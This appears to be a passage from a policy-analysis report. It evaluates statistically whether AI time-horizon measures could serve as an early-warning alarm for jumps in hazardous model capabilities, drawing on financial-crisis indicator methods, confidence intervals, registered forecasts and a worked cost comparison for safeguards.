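The alarm was on in 16 of the 20 months that were followed by a jump within twelve months, and in 8 of the 52 that were not. The ratio of the false alarm rate to the hit rate is therefore (8/52) ÷ (16/20), or 0.19. The chance of a jump within twelve months was 28% across all months and 67% in months with the alarm on. On paper, the time horizon is a slightly better indicator than the best one for currency crises.

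The one-hour alarm's ratio of 0.19 makes it look far better than the record justifies, because all 24 entries with the alarm on come from a single alarm that happened to sound before a year with many jumps. The four-hour alarm's ratio is also 0.19, but that alarm was on at the start of only one month in the period. With the 24-month window that economists used, the window would not yet have ended for any month with the one-hour alarm on.

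Even with decades of data from many countries, economists have trouble telling whether an indicator can predict financial crises or only fits past ones by chance. *Predicting Financial Crises* points out that the signals method can't make this distinction by itself, and uses resampling to test for it. *Signaling Crises* presents evidence that thresholds tuned on past crises do worse on new ones. Edison (2000) evaluated the method for the US Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it picked up signs of trouble in Asia months before the crisis of July 1997, but also frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came.

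### What four events can show

An exact binomial interval gives the range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with a result. For two hits in four, the range is 7% to 93%. A rule with a true hit rate of 7% would get two or more hits in four about one time in forty, and a rule with a true hit rate of 93% would get two or fewer about as often.

| Result | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 1–91% |
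| 2 of 4 | 50% | 7–93% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 10–65% |
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 28–85% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |

Leaving out one event changes the strict result a lot. Without one of the misses, the hit rate rises from 50% to 67%, and without one of the hits it falls to 33%. Without the replication jump, the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0.19 to 0.32, and the time horizon is no longer better than the real exchange rate.

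Even a rule with a perfect record would need at least five events to beat a coin toss at the 5% level. A coin would get four out of four right 6.3% of the time and five out of five right 3.1% of the time. This is a one-sided test of whether the rule is better than the coin. A two-sided test, which also allows for the rule being worse, would require six out of six.

These calculations assume that events are independent, which is almost certainly wrong. Reasoning training probably contributed to several of the 2025 jumps in the first table, while also lengthening time horizons. If one change in training causes five jumps, predicting all five should count as a single hit.

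Statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ events fall into groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the events carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The twelve jumps fall roughly into three waves, in 2024, the first half of 2025 and 2026, with four jumps each on average. Nobody knows the correlation, but at 0.5 the twelve jumps would count as 4.8, and at 1 they would count as three. The outcomes suggest that it's high. The one-hour alarm missed every jump in the 2024 wave, hit three of five in the 2025 wave and hit all four in 2026.

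### More events, reruns and registered forecasts

Waiting for more jumps is the slowest way to learn more. Narrowing the interval to about 20 percentage points either side of 50% would take 24 independent events. The strict list has grown by about one and a half jumps a year, so the 20 still needed would take about 13 years. Progress may well be faster than that, but then the early events would be a weaker guide to the later ones.

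Rerunning old models on hazard tests would give both a horizon and a hazard score for every model, including those that set no records, though it can't add new jumps. With six models, a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98. With thirty, the interval would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.90. The real gain in precision would be smaller, because models from the same company resemble each other. Reruns would also correct some dates in the first table, but they can't show whether anyone would have recognised the warning at the time.

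Forecasts registered in advance can show that, because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. For example, a co-author of Active Site's trial, writing for METR (2026), found it very useful to have predictions on record, and the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Forecasters can also say beforehand how a result would change their estimates, which tells officials roughly how seriously to take it if it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

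Many forecasts of one trial are still forecasts of one event, so all 77 respondents could be wrong for the same reason, such as not knowing how often models would give bad advice. Trials are also slow and expensive. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that evaluators run on every model.

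Of the three, reruns probably offer the most information per month of work about whether the two measures are correlated. Registered forecasts are better evidence of whether a warning rule would have helped someone who didn't yet know the outcome.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

An official can't decide whether to act on an alarm from the hit rate alone, because missed jumps and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Central banks allow for this difference. For example, O'Brien and Wosser's *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises* judges indicators partly by a "usefulness" measure that accounts for how policymakers weigh false signals against missed crises.

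Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards against one hazard cost £30 million for one year. A jump in that year costs £100 million if the government is unprepared, and having safeguards ready in time averts £60 million of that. A false alarm therefore wastes £30 million. A miss also costs £30 million more than preparing would have, because the government loses the £60 million that safeguards would have averted but saves the £30 million they cost. Since the two mistakes cost the same, the government should prepare whenever the chance of a jump is above 50%.

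Suppose the official also trusts the figures from the noise-to-signal calculation. The alarm is on a third of the time, and the chance of a jump is 67% when the alarm is on and 8% when it is off.

| Policy | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Never prepare | £27.8 million |
| Always prepare | £41.1 million |
| Prepare when the alarm is on | £24.4 million |

Following the alarm saves £3.4 million a year compared with doing nothing, though the saving depends heavily on the price of the safeguards. The alarm changes the official's decision only if the safeguards cost between £5 million and £40 million. Below that range, the official should prepare even when the alarm is off, and above it, the official should not prepare even when the alarm is on.

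If a missed jump could be catastrophic, safeguards are nearly always worth having, whatever the indicator shows. With £600 million at stake instead of £60 million, the official should prepare whenever the chance of a jump is above 5%, because one miss costs as much as nineteen false alarms. The indicator might still help the official decide how strict the safeguards should be.

Short notice reduces how much safeguards are worth. According to the METR post, recent safeguards against biological and chemical misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. If the warning comes only seven weeks ahead, as the four-hour alarm did for replication, the safeguards might avert £20 million of harm instead of £60 million. Even with the alarm on, the official should then pay at most about £13 million for them, so the £30 million safeguards are no longer worth buying.

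A miss is also more serious once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can't take them back. A company that hosts its own model can still tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, so a few months' delay may be tolerable.
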